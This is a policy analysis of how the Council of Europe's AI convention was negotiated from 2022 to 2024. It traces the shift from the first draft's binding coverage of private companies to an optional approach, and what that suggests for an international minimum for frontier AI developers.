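# How the Council of Europe AI Convention Lost Its Specific Duties, and What That Implies for an International Minimum for Frontier AI Developers

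## The convention, and how to tell whether a treaty duty is specific

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The foreign ministers of the Council's 46 member states adopted it in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024, and governments began signing it in Vilnius on 5 September. States that join commit to keeping the design, use and retirement of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

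The first draft of the convention, from June 2022, would have bound both public authorities and private companies and banned some uses of AI. The final text lets each state choose how it deals with companies, bans no use outright, and consists mostly of broad principles. Comparing the drafts requires some knowledge of how Council of Europe treaties work and a consistent test for whether a treaty duty is specific.

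### The Council of Europe and its treaties

European governments founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, which can pass laws that apply directly in its 27 member states. The Council of Europe cannot do this; it drafts treaties that governments can choose to join. The European Convention on Human Rights is the best known. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, also points to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and Convention 108+ on data protection, both of which gained support outside Europe.

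That wider reach was one of the organisation's reasons for taking up AI. When its Committee of Ministers made AI a priority in July 2019, Hoxtell reports, it stressed how widely states had adopted its existing conventions. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe later joined the talks as observers, without a vote: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Union also took part in its own right, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification of the convention on 15 May 2026.

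Adopting a treaty fixes its wording but binds nobody. By signing, a state shows that it intends to join and becomes a signatory. It becomes a party when it later ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, and so accepts its duties. Those duties begin only when the treaty enters into force. Under Article 30 of the certified text (Council of Europe, 2024), this requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait, so a fifth qualifying ratification on 10 March would bring it into force on 1 July. By mid-June 2026, only the European Union had ratified, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

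Only the 46 members, the European Union and the eleven observer states can sign. Other countries, such as India and Brazil, must wait until the treaty is in force and then obtain an invitation. According to a Treaty Office note (Council of Europe, 2025), the country's foreign minister usually writes to the Secretary General, the Secretariat consults all member states and any non-member parties, and the Committee of Ministers decides. Every existing party must agree, so each will be able to veto newcomers to a treaty that the Council of Europe presented as global when it was adopted. An invitation lapses after five years.

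### What the convention contains

The convention has 36 articles. Articles 4 and 5 oblige each party to keep AI activities consistent with its human rights obligations and to protect its democratic institutions, including independent courts. Articles 7 to 13 set out principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Each of these articles is at most a few lines long. The article on accountability requires measures "to ensure accountability and responsibility" where AI harms any of the values the treaty protects, but it does not specify who must answer for such harm or how they would be made to do so.

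The articles on remedies are more detailed. Where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, a party must ensure that relevant information about it is documented and given to the bodies authorised to have it. People affected by a decision must have enough information to contest it and must be able to complain to a competent authority. Parties must also try to ensure, as the context allows, that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

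Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must be proportionate to how severe and likely the harm is, and they include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. A party must also consider whether to ban any use that it judges incompatible with those values.

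A Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the states that have joined, handles follow-up. Each party reports to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. Each must also have at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The treaty excludes national defence entirely, and excludes national security and early research on certain conditions.

Nearly all of these duties begin with the words "Each Party shall", and a party is a state or the European Union, never a company. If a developer sells a recruitment system that discriminates against women, the convention itself gives a rejected applicant no claim against the developer. The applicant has to rely on the state's law and remedies, which the convention requires to be adequate.

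States have considerable latitude in meeting that obligation. The Council of Europe (2024) issued an explanatory report with the treaty as an aid to understanding, not as an authoritative interpretation. The report says that the drafters did not intend to create new human rights, and that the recurring phrase "adopt or maintain" lets a state pass a new law or rely on an existing one. Guidance, administrative practice and support for industry self-regulation can also count as measures. Two parties could therefore carry out the same article with very different results for the companies on their territory.

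### Why the convention bears on frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The convention has no separate rules for them. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, however, its negotiators took into account the G7's voluntary code of conduct of October 2023, which was written specifically for organisations developing advanced AI systems.

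In this report, a floor is a minimum set of duties that every participating state would impose on frontier AI developers. It might include testing for dangerous capabilities before release, or reporting serious accidents to a regulator. States could demand more, just as Article 22 of the convention lets each party grant wider protection than the treaty requires.

The convention is useful evidence of how detailed a negotiated international minimum would be, because governments with different attitudes to regulation, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the members of the European Union, had to agree on wording that could bind them. Earlier international texts on AI were voluntary, so they offer little guidance. Hoxtell describes a tension in the talks between depth, meaning how demanding and exact a treaty's duties are, and breadth, meaning how many important states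 join it. Negotiators of an international minimum would probably face the same tension.

The comparison is loose, though. China, home to several leading developers, took no part in the talks. The convention also covers everything from welfare payments to border control, while a floor would concern a few companies and their largest models.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

People who call a treaty "weak" or "vague" may mean different faults. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates these faults into three dimensions, each of which can be high or low regardless of the others.

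Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds. Unconditional duties bind most, such as the rule in the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations that an embassy's archives are inviolable at any time and in any place. Duties with conditions or escape clauses rank next, followed by duties only to try, and then by texts that disclaim legal force. A binding treaty can contain several of these grades, as the AI convention does. Under Article 8, a party "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure" adequate transparency. Under Article 15, it "shall seek to ensure" that people know they are dealing with a machine. Under Article 13, it is "called upon to enable, as appropriate," supervised environments for testing, which creates almost no obligation.

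Precision is the degree to which a rule spells out what a state must achieve and by what means. Abbott and colleagues illustrate it with traffic law. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour tells drivers in advance what they may not do, while a ban on reckless driving leaves a court to decide afterwards whether a driver broke it. Broad standards can work well in a country whose courts build up precedents. Few international bodies play that role, so governments, including those the duties were meant to restrain, mostly interpret vague treaty duties for themselves. Precise wording therefore matters more in a treaty than in a national statute.

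Delegation is the extent to which states give a third party authority to interpret the rules, apply them, settle disputes or make further rules. It ranges from courts with binding judgments, through arbitration and mediation, to forums where governments talk. Strong delegation can make up for loose wording. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community prohibited agreements that distorted competition in very general terms, and European judges and officials turned that prohibition into a rich body of law. Conversely, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime in 1998 because it wanted to limit the discretion of the future International Criminal Court. *The Concept of International Delegation* makes the general point that precision is a sign of strong legalization but may also be a sign that states have delegated little.

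Comparing drafts of the AI convention also requires asking whose conduct a duty covers, because a duty could be strict, exact and closely supervised and still apply only to government departments. The comparison therefore uses four criteria: who is bound, how strong the obligation is, how precise it is, and who interprets it and checks compliance.

The yardstick measures how specific a duty is, which Abbott and colleagues keep separate from how demanding it is. They note that drivers who usually do 50 may slow down more for a sign that reads "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. Exact wording can also create loopholes. But they expect that, in most rules that require or forbid something, general wording lets governments read the rule in their own favour.

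### One duty written in two ways

Two invented clauses about testing AI models before release show how the yardstick works. The vague one reads:

> Each Party shall, as appropriate, take measures to promote adequate testing of advanced AI systems before release.

The exact one reads:

> Each Party shall prohibit by law any company from releasing a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations until an independent laboratory has tested whether the model can help a user make a biological weapon. The company shall send the full results to the national regulator at least 30 days before release. A panel of experts elected by the Parties may inspect the results and shall publish a finding on whether the Party has complied.

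| | Vague clause | Exact clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The state; no mention of companies | The state, which must bind every company above the threshold |
| Strength of obligation | To promote testing, "as appropriate" | To prohibit release without a test |
| Precision | "Adequate" and "advanced" left open | Threshold, subject of the test, tester and deadline all fixed |
| Who interprets and checks | Each state for itself | An elected panel that publishes findings |

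One government could meet the vague clause by putting a page of advice on a ministry website and another by setting up a full licensing system, and neither would have good grounds to accuse the other of a breach. Governments could settle most disputes under the exact clause by checking the training figures, the laboratory's report and two dates.

A small edit can change the clause on one part of the yardstick without affecting the others. Replacing "shall prohibit" with "shall endeavour to prohibit" weakens the obligation but leaves the threshold and the deadline as exact as before. Deleting the last sentence leaves the clause strict and precise but lets each state judge its own compliance. Changing "any company" to "any public authority" means the clause no longer covers frontier AI developers. If the threshold were set far above any model a company could train, all four entries in the table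 would stay the same, but the clause would have no practical effect.

If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall below the threshold in the exact clause, but the vague clause would still cover them.

### Dilution and deliberate generality

The convention's drafters had a similar reason for writing broadly. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, they kept the principles general so that states could apply them flexibly in rapidly changing contexts. The Committee of Ministers had also asked them for a framework convention with "general common principles". A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and principles and leaves the detail to national law or later instruments.

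Treaties of this kind are common. Abbott and colleagues classify two earlier ones, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and the European framework convention on national minorities, as high in obligation and low in precision and delegation. They say such vagueness is usually deliberate, not a drafting failure. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, likewise stress that governments, companies and activists often prefer softer arrangements to hard ones.

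General wording in the final text therefore does not by itself show that anything was lost in the negotiations. Dilution here means a loss between drafts in who is bound, how exactly the duty is stated, or who checks compliance, so showing it requires comparing at least two versions. The accountability article would have been diluted if an earlier version had named a responsible body and a later one had dropped it, even if the negotiators had good reasons. If the article had been a single broad sentence from the start, its vagueness would be deliberate. A first draft can also contain proposals that no government has yet accepted, so the disappearance of a clause does not prove that states had ever agreed to it.

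Governments can also add detail after a framework convention is finished. Two years after the ozone convention, they added the Montreal Protocol, which has precise and binding rules. But agreements do not always develop this way. Abbott and colleagues mention whaling, where the rules changed in substance but became no more law-like, and exchange rates, where legalization declined once governments let their currencies float. The AI convention's explanatory report says that major changes would be made through separate protocols and that the ordinary amendment procedure is mainly for minor ones. Even a minor amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

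## How the negotiation was run and where bargaining power lay

Governments settled on a broad, binding treaty before they began negotiating its wording. In September 2019 the Council of Europe set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence to advise on whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. Only member states could make decisions, but other governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups could speak, send written proposals and join the working groups. In December 2020, as Hoxtell recounts, the committee published a feasibility study that favoured a new framework convention over a voluntary text or an update of existing treaties.

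More than 200 respondents answered a consultation in the spring of 2021. Most supported binding rules, but they disagreed about whether to regulate companies directly and how strong monitoring and enforcement should be. Governments later divided over the same two questions. The preparatory committee finished its work in December 2021 with a report on possible elements of a treaty. According to the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023), the first draft, from June 2022, took up most of that report's ideas. Much of the draft therefore came from a committee in which campaigners had a say and no government was yet negotiating its own commitments.

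### The negotiating committee and its rules

In January 2022 a new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took over to negotiate the treaty. Its mandate, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), gave each member state one vote. The European Union and the first six observer states could attend without a vote, as could several internet companies and about twenty business, academic and civil society organisations. The deadline was 15 November 2023. Seven three-day meetings were planned, which gave the committee 21 days in full session to write the treaty.

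At its first session, in April 2022, the committee chose a binding treaty open to states outside Europe and asked its chair to write a draft, according to a list of decisions from the Council of Europe (2022). The June 2022 draft was therefore the proposal of the chair, Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who worked with the Council of Europe's secretariat.

Delegations first discussed the draft in September 2022. Some, particularly from outside Europe, wanted to agree on the overall direction before discussing clauses, and asked for a text that reflected more than a European point of view. Some argued for concentrating on public authorities. The official report does not name these delegations, and the reports of later sessions rarely name any. Most of what outsiders know about individual governments' positions comes from leaks, observers in the room and interviews.

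Hoxtell's study for the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank, is the fullest account of this kind. It draws on seven anonymous interviews from July and August 2025, more than a year after the talks ended. The interviewees were a government negotiator, two members of the committee's steering bureau, a European Commission representative, an AI expert, and one representative each from civil society and business.

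### Why the European Commission slowed the talks

At the September 2022 session, the European Union announced that neither the Commission nor any EU member state could yet take an official position on the draft. This limited the Commission and 27 of the 46 voting states to asking questions.

The reason was that, under EU law, only the Union can conclude an international agreement that may affect common EU rules or alter their scope, and the Commission needs authorisation from the member governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, to negotiate it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) later applied that rule to the convention because the convention overlaps so heavily with the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems across the Union. The Act was still a bill in 2022, and a treaty finished first might have contradicted it or limited what EU legislators could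 still change.

In August, before the September session, the Commission wrote to EU governments telling them to stop engaging in the negotiations, according to a report by the news outlet Euractiv. The civil liberties organisation Statewatch cites that report in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Statewatch also published a leaked compilation of comments on the draft, dated 8 September 2022. Its contents list includes Malta, an EU member, so not every member state stayed silent.

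The committee postponed its November 2022 session until January. Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022) blamed the delay on the EU's announcement, which had surprised the civil society groups attending the talks. The Council of the EU granted the mandate on 21 November in *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022). According to Hoxtell, Commission officials had deliberately slowed the talks until then, and serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. That account rests on two anonymous interviews, but one was with the Commission's own representative, so it does not come only from critics.

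CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development* reports that eight civil society organisations protested against the delay. Global Partners Digital pointed out that the AI Act would do little for people in Council of Europe states outside the EU, who would have to wait longer for any binding protection. However, if drafting had gone ahead in 2022, more than half of the voting members would have been unable to respond.

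The mandate also made the Commission the negotiator for all the EU states and, by Hoxtell's account, the Commission kept tight control over their coordination. It could give or withhold the agreement of a very large bloc. But its first concern was to protect the AI Act, which would give people in the EU detailed rules whatever the convention contained.

### The three readings

The committee went through the whole text three times. In January 2023 it agreed to work from Schneider's revised draft, without committing any delegation to the contents. Schneider had finished the draft only the week before, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023). The committee started with the final clauses, the preamble and the follow-up arrangements, and left most of the substantive duties for later.

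In April 2023, the committee reached the question of which activities and organisations the treaty would cover. The Council of Europe's *5th Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that delegations at that session doubted they could finish by September, as the original timetable required, and that many wanted a second reading. According to the Council of Europe's *6th Plenary Meeting* (2023), in June they completed the first reading, learned that the work would run into 2024, asked Schneider to consolidate the text, and decided to hold informal drafting meetings until December. The consolidated text became the July 2023 draft.

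The second reading ran from October to December 2023, starting just after Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay had joined as observer states. According to the Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting* (2023), the secretariat wanted the December session to produce a draft prepared by the committee, whereas earlier drafts had come from the chair and the secretariat. The December draft is therefore better evidence of what governments would accept than the earlier ones.

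For the third reading, which opened in January 2024, the secretariat printed settled passages in black and open ones in red. Schneider asked delegations to leave the black text alone and look for compromises on the red, according to the Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024). The delegations were still discussing whether the treaty should cover companies and national security.

By then the Council of Europe was planning to adopt the convention at its 75th anniversary celebrations in early May 2024, so officials told delegations that the March session had to be the last. A fixed deadline tends to favour governments that would accept having no treaty over those that want one on time. The committee approved the text at that session, held from 11 to 14 March, and the ministers adopted it on 17 May.

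### Why states without a vote had leverage

Under the formal rules, the United States, Canada and Japan had less power than Andorra or San Marino. But Hoxtell's interviewees say the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks, although neither had a vote.

Votes gave states little bargaining power because a majority could approve a clause but could not make any state join the treaty. The EU's members held 27 of the 46 votes. If they had used them to pass a text that the United States rejected, the treaty would not have included the country where many of the largest AI companies are based. The official reports of the sessions from January 2023 onwards record no counted vote on the text.

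The organisers cared a great deal about getting states outside Europe to join. At the September 2022 session Jan Kleijssen, a Council of Europe director, described a rare chance to set standards with global reach, and warned that undemocratic states might otherwise set them. The model was the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Global Partners Digital noted that the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel had joined that convention and were taking part in the AI talks. When ministers adopted the AI convention, the Council of Europe's Secretary General presented it as a standard supported by states on different continents, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*. A treaty ratified only by European governments would not have met that standard of support.

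A refusal to sign was therefore a serious threat. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom made this threat in the dispute over private companies, and that the January 2024 session ended in stalemate. Hoxtell's government interviewee likewise said US negotiators insisted that they could sign only if each state could choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to companies. The committee's official reports mention no threats. Unlike the other four, the United Kingdom was a Council of Europe member state, so it could vote on the treaty as well as stay out of it.

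The strength of such a threat depends on what each side would lose if the talks failed. The Biden administration wanted a treaty too. According to Hoxtell, it hoped to build agreement among democracies on how governments should use AI, partly to help it in its rivalry with China. It could get most of that from a convention limited to public authorities. The EU's members would have the AI Act in any case, and many of their governments put wide membership ahead of strict wording. Neither of the two dominant negotiators therefore had much to lose at home from a weaker rule on companies. However, the United States did give way to the EU on national security.

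### What US negotiators could promise

The United States had no general statute on AI during the talks, and Congress was still debating whether to pass one. The Biden administration could act through executive orders, which direct the federal government and must stay within the powers that existing law gives the president. Its October 2023 order on AI applied largely to federal agencies.

US officials could therefore commit to rules on the government's own use of AI. Those rules could also cover contractors, because Congress had already authorised the executive to set terms for companies working on the government's behalf. A duty to regulate every private developer would have required a law that did not exist. Hoxtell's interviews with the government negotiator and the Commission representative suggest that US officials did not want to get ahead of domestic policymaking, so they supported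 high-level principles and a focus on public authorities.

This limit probably made the refusal more convincing, because other delegations could not expect to persuade the officials to grant a concession that they had no power to make.

It does not fully explain the US position. The administration could have signed a stricter text and then asked Congress for the necessary law before ratifying, though that would have been politically difficult and might well have failed. Hoxtell also notes a less technical motive, which is that the eventual compromise spared Washington the embarrassment of openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. The commitments the president could make without Congress were also fragile, since the Trump administration later rescinded the order.

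### Who closed the drafting group

In September 2022 the committee set up a drafting group to write the text between full sessions and limited it to potential parties to the treaty. This rule admitted the observer states, because they might one day join, but excluded campaign groups and companies.

| | Vote | Full sessions | Drafting group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 member states | One each | Yes | Yes |
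| European Union | None of its own | Yes | Yes |
| Observer states | None | Yes | Yes |
| Civil society and companies | None | Yes | No |

The United States proposed the arrangement, and Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in favour, according to *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation that attended the talks. The ICC adds that the committee never formally approved the proposal, although the minutes presented it as approved. The Council of Europe's official list of decisions from that session (2022) does record it as a decision.

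To explain the discrepancy, Statewatch quotes Euractiv, whose anonymous sources said that the United States had pressed the secretariat, which wanted the country to sign. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* also names the United States as the proposer, but it relies on the same Euractiv reporting. The ICC's account is an independent source on who made the proposal, but only the anonymous sources support the claim about pressure on the secretariat.

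Governments confirmed the exclusion of observers from the drafting group in January 2023. AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials, the Istanbul Bar Association and other observers had written to Schneider asking for seats in the group or, failing that, permission to watch. Four member states supported closer observation. The ICC names Slovenia and Austria among the sympathetic delegations, and reports that the other countries went along once the United Kingdom and the EU suggested upholding the decision. According to two of Hoxtell's interviewees, the Commission had at first preferred open drafting but gave way when some EU governments sided with the United Kingdom and the United States. European governments could therefore have ended the exclusion that the United States started, but chose not to.

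Officials told Hoxtell that the committee had closed the drafting group mainly because a group of states would work faster and because leaks of national positions had been complicating the talks. Schneider similarly argued in February 2023 that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public. At that session the secretariat raised the classification of documents from "restricted" to "confidential" in response to recent leaks, according to the Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting* (2023). Those leaks came months after the decision to close the drafting group, so they explain the tighter secrecy of 2023 better than they explain the decision itself.

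### What the closed group did to scrutiny

Schneider told the critics that outsiders could still take part in the process. They could propose wording at a full session before the drafting group met, receive the new text and the reasons for changes within days, and comment again at the next session. The committee also published the January 2023 draft, as the Swiss government had requested in its comments on the first draft.

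Outsiders could therefore see what had changed, but not which government had asked for the change or what that government had offered in return. According to Hoxtell's business interviewee, confidentiality also stopped organisations from showing drafts to their own members. In December 2023 the secretariat scheduled the drafting session before the full session so that everyone could discuss the newest text, but delegations received that text only one day in advance.

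Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) argued that the closed group contradicted the committee's own mandate, which called for strengthening the "meaningful participation of civil society". The mandate did not promise a seat at every meeting, and Schneider maintained that full sessions and written comments were enough. But the preparatory committee had let civil society organisations into its working groups, so they lost access just as governments started to make binding choices. The excluded organisations' *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (January 2023) asked negotiators to treat the preparatory committee's final report as a baseline for the treaty.

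Government officials told Hoxtell that campaigners' arguments affected national positions and some of the wording, especially in the explanatory report. Hoxtell also credits the campaigners with helping to secure the duty to assess AI's effects on human rights and democracy. Nobody can check how much they changed without the drafting group's records. At the last session, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions objected to both the text and the way the committee had examined it, according to the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024). Equinet, a network of 48 public equality bodies, joined part of that statement and published its own critical observations the day after the session ended (Equinet, 2024).

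The leaked comments of September 2022 are one of the few direct sources on government positions. According to Statewatch, the UK submission stressed the risk of burdening companies and, unlike several others, did not call for the treaty to cover the private sector. British officials had labelled the UK comments "initial official-level views", written while the country was between governments, so they are weak evidence of settled policy. Statewatch is also probably wrong that the June 2022 draft applied only to public-sector AI, because ICC told its members in *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022) that the draft covered private activities as well.

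### Why companies said little

Companies were also shut out of the drafting group but complained much less. Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Telefónica and the ICC took part in the full sessions at various points. According to Hoxtell, business representatives saw early on that the treaty would consist of broad principles for governments to interpret and would place no direct duties on companies. US firms expected no new regulation from it, and European firms would have to comply with the AI Act regardless. Business attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft.

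The ICC's reports, written during the talks, fit this explanation. In September 2022 the ICC already thought it highly likely that individual states would decide how to regulate companies. It worried mainly that the convention would clash with the AI Act, especially if it made a detailed risk assessment method compulsory. In January 2023 Slovakia warned that imposing the method on private companies could reduce uptake. The committee then agreed to develop it as a separate, non-binding document, which removed much of the concern. Businesses also wanted a narrow definition of AI, in line with the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and they opposed blanket obligations for very different kinds of firm. Most governments in the talks were sympathetic, so companies had little need to press their case.

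Records of meetings in Strasbourg cannot show what companies asked of officials in Washington, London or Brussels, and Hoxtell interviewed only one business representative. How little companies said in Strasbourg is also a poor guide to how frontier AI developers would respond to an international minimum, because compulsory testing or incident reporting would apply directly to a handful of firms, giving them far more reason to fight over the wording.

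## How the duty to cover companies became a choice

The June 2022 draft would have required states that joined the convention to apply it to companies as well as to their own departments. The final text requires them to "address" the risks that companies create, but lets them choose how. Delegations disputed the clause until the last session, in March 2024, and their compromise appears in none of the earlier published drafts.

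### Companies in the first two drafts

Article 4 of the June 2022 draft, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), committed each party to apply the convention to the design, development and application of AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors".

Elsewhere, the draft defined an "artificial intelligence provider" as any person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, in order to put it into service. A frontier AI developer preparing a model for release would have counted as a provider. The treaty duties, however, fell on states. Each state would have had to use national law to oblige providers and users to take "all necessary preventive and mitigating measures" for any system that posed a significant risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and to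 keep records of the process.

Some governments disliked this breadth from the start. In the leaked comments of September 2022 (Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022)), Japan called the scope "unclear and too broad". Switzerland asked for a distinction between the responsibilities of public and private actors, with specific requirements for governments where appropriate. The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, a Council of Europe body, instead regretted that the draft's stricter rules applied only to the public sector, because it considered discrimination by private bodies no less frequent or damaging.

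Schneider's revision of January 2023, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), kept the words "public or private actors" but applied the convention only to AI systems used in contexts described in three other articles. Two of these dealt with decisions by public authorities and with democratic institutions. The third, Article 8, dealt with goods and services in "essential areas", an open-ended list that included health, housing, education, employment, finance and digital information. In those areas, a state would have had to ensure that AI was used in line with any national or international law that already required public bodies or companies to respect human rights. It would also have had to give companies guidance on preventing harm.

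A bank that used AI to score loan applicants, or a firm that used it to screen job candidates, would still have fallen within the treaty. However, Article 8 required companies to do only what other laws already required, and the treaty's scope now depended on how someone used a system. A developer that had trained a general-purpose model but not yet put it to any particular use could have argued that the convention did not cover it. A government could have replied that the scope clause covered relevant systems throughout their lifecycle.

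*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025), a legal analysis of the treaty and its drafts, treats the first two drafts as largely similar. Both use the same key phrase about companies, but its scope was narrower in the January 2023 draft.

### The American opt-in proposal

From the start of the talks, the United States had wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies, according to Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023). At the session in early June 2023, it presented a more flexible version. Any party could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction" to AI other than that developed or used by the state or on its behalf. It could do so when signing or ratifying, or at any later time.

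This is an opt-in rule, under which companies are left out unless a state includes them. The European Commission later defended an opt-out rule, under which companies are included unless a state excludes them. The two rules give different results only when a government does nothing. Suppose 40 states join, and 10 want to cover companies, 10 do not, and 20 have no strong view. An opt-in treaty would probably cover companies in 10 states, and an opt-out treaty in 30.

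Euractiv called the American approach unusual because treaties that allow such flexibility normally let states opt out of particular parts or enter reservations. The opt-in helped the Biden administration, which could not regulate private developers without Congress, by letting it sign without saying anything about companies.

Accounts of who supported the United States differ slightly. Euractiv named the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel in June 2023. Hoxtell names Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, as does CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*, which describes the last session in March 2024. Akin Gump lists all four countries. Japan's support is unsurprising, whenever it began, because it had complained about the scope of the first draft.

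Euractiv reported that the EU opposed the proposal, but that the committee's secretariat tolerated it to encourage wide participation. One anonymous source told the outlet that officials also hoped the United States would pay for promoting the AI treaty abroad, as it did for the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. No other account supports that claim, and the wish for American membership is enough to explain why the secretariat tolerated the proposal.

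### What the July 2023 draft left out

Schneider and the secretariat prepared the next draft, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), within weeks of the American proposal. It combined Schneider's own proposals with provisions that governments had provisionally agreed on. Stoyanova found that it dropped the phrase about public and private actors, along with the definitions of AI provider and AI user, and describes the change as the removal of direct regulation of private actors. Later versions restored neither the phrase nor the definitions.

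That may overstate the effect of the deletion. If a treaty applies to AI activities without specifying whose, the ordinary reading is that it applies to everyone's. The December 2023 draft had a clause that also did not specify whose activities it covered. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician who followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, read the clause this way and supported it precisely because it did not exclude companies. By July 2023, the treaty had lost its clearest statement that companies were covered, along with the terms "provider" and "user", which had made it possible to assign duties to companies. It was unclear whether the general duty had gone too.

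The timing suggests that the deletion was a response to the American proposal, but no public document shows who asked for it. When Stoyanova requested the negotiating records, the secretariat replied in April 2025 that the preparatory works, including states' positions, were not public.

### Three options in December 2023

Governments disagreed about the convention's scope at the end of the second reading, so the December 2023 draft, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), offered three versions of the scope clause.

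Option A applied the convention to all AI activities that could interfere with the values it protects, whether a public body or a company carried them out.

Option B applied the convention to public authorities and those acting on their behalf. For private entities, each state would take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention", and its government could decide which steps were appropriate.

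Option C had the same general scope as Option A, but its chapter on implementation treated public authorities and companies differently. States would take "all appropriate measures, including legislation" to ensure that public authorities met the convention's requirements, while for companies they would take steps "to address progressively risks and impacts". International human rights law has long used progressive realisation for rights that poorer states cannot secure at once, such as health care and housing. A government that moves slowly towards such a goal does not necessarily breach its duty, so the word "progressively" would have made a breach hard to prove.

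Each of the three options gave every party some duty about companies, so none was an opt-in or an opt-out. Even the weakest required more than the American proposal, which required nothing from a state that stayed silent. However, the committee marked the whole draft as subject to reservations, so no government had committed itself to any option.

### The deadlock over the default

Negotiators returned to the choice between opt-in and opt-out at the January 2024 session but did not reach a decision. According to Hoxtell, the Commission argued that leaving companies out would make the treaty less effective at regulating AI's impact on society. Its officials wanted the convention to make clear that companies have responsibilities too, even if states had some freedom over how to carry them out. An opt-out also fitted best with the AI Act, which binds both public and private bodies. Supporters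 of the opt-in replied that it would attract governments unwilling or politically unable to regulate their companies.

Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reports that the Commission had offered the opt-out as a concession to American concerns. Either rule would have let the United States keep its companies outside the treaty. By January 2024, therefore, the two main negotiators were arguing about which governments would have to make a public declaration and what would happen in states that made none. They were no longer arguing about whether every party must apply the convention to companies.

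The Commission also had limited support from the governments it represented. Hoxtell lists Germany, France, Spain, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania among those that put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text.

Civil society organisations rejected both the opt-in and the reasoning behind it. AlgorithmWatch warned in January 2024 that the options under discussion would keep companies "widely out of scope". Other campaigners, quoted by Hoxtell, argued that most of the risks to human rights come from how companies design and use AI. In March, civil society groups and experts wrote in an open letter that excluding the private sector would give companies "a blank check".

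A separate letter to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, which Ævarsdóttir quotes, argued more practically that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States could claim an exception for itself rather than ask every other country "to sacrifice safeguards they are prepared to establish". This was a good answer to the American legal difficulty, because an exception for one country would have left the general rule intact, whereas an opt-in changed the rule for everyone. But it would have required the United States to claim the exception openly, which the Biden administration wanted to avoid. The final text ruled out such an exception anyway, since it forbids reservations except under a clause for federal states.

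The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, joined the critics on 11 March 2024, the first day of the last session. It pointed out that ministers had asked for an instrument "of a transversal character", or one that cuts across sectors, and that limiting the treaty to public authorities would contradict this aim.

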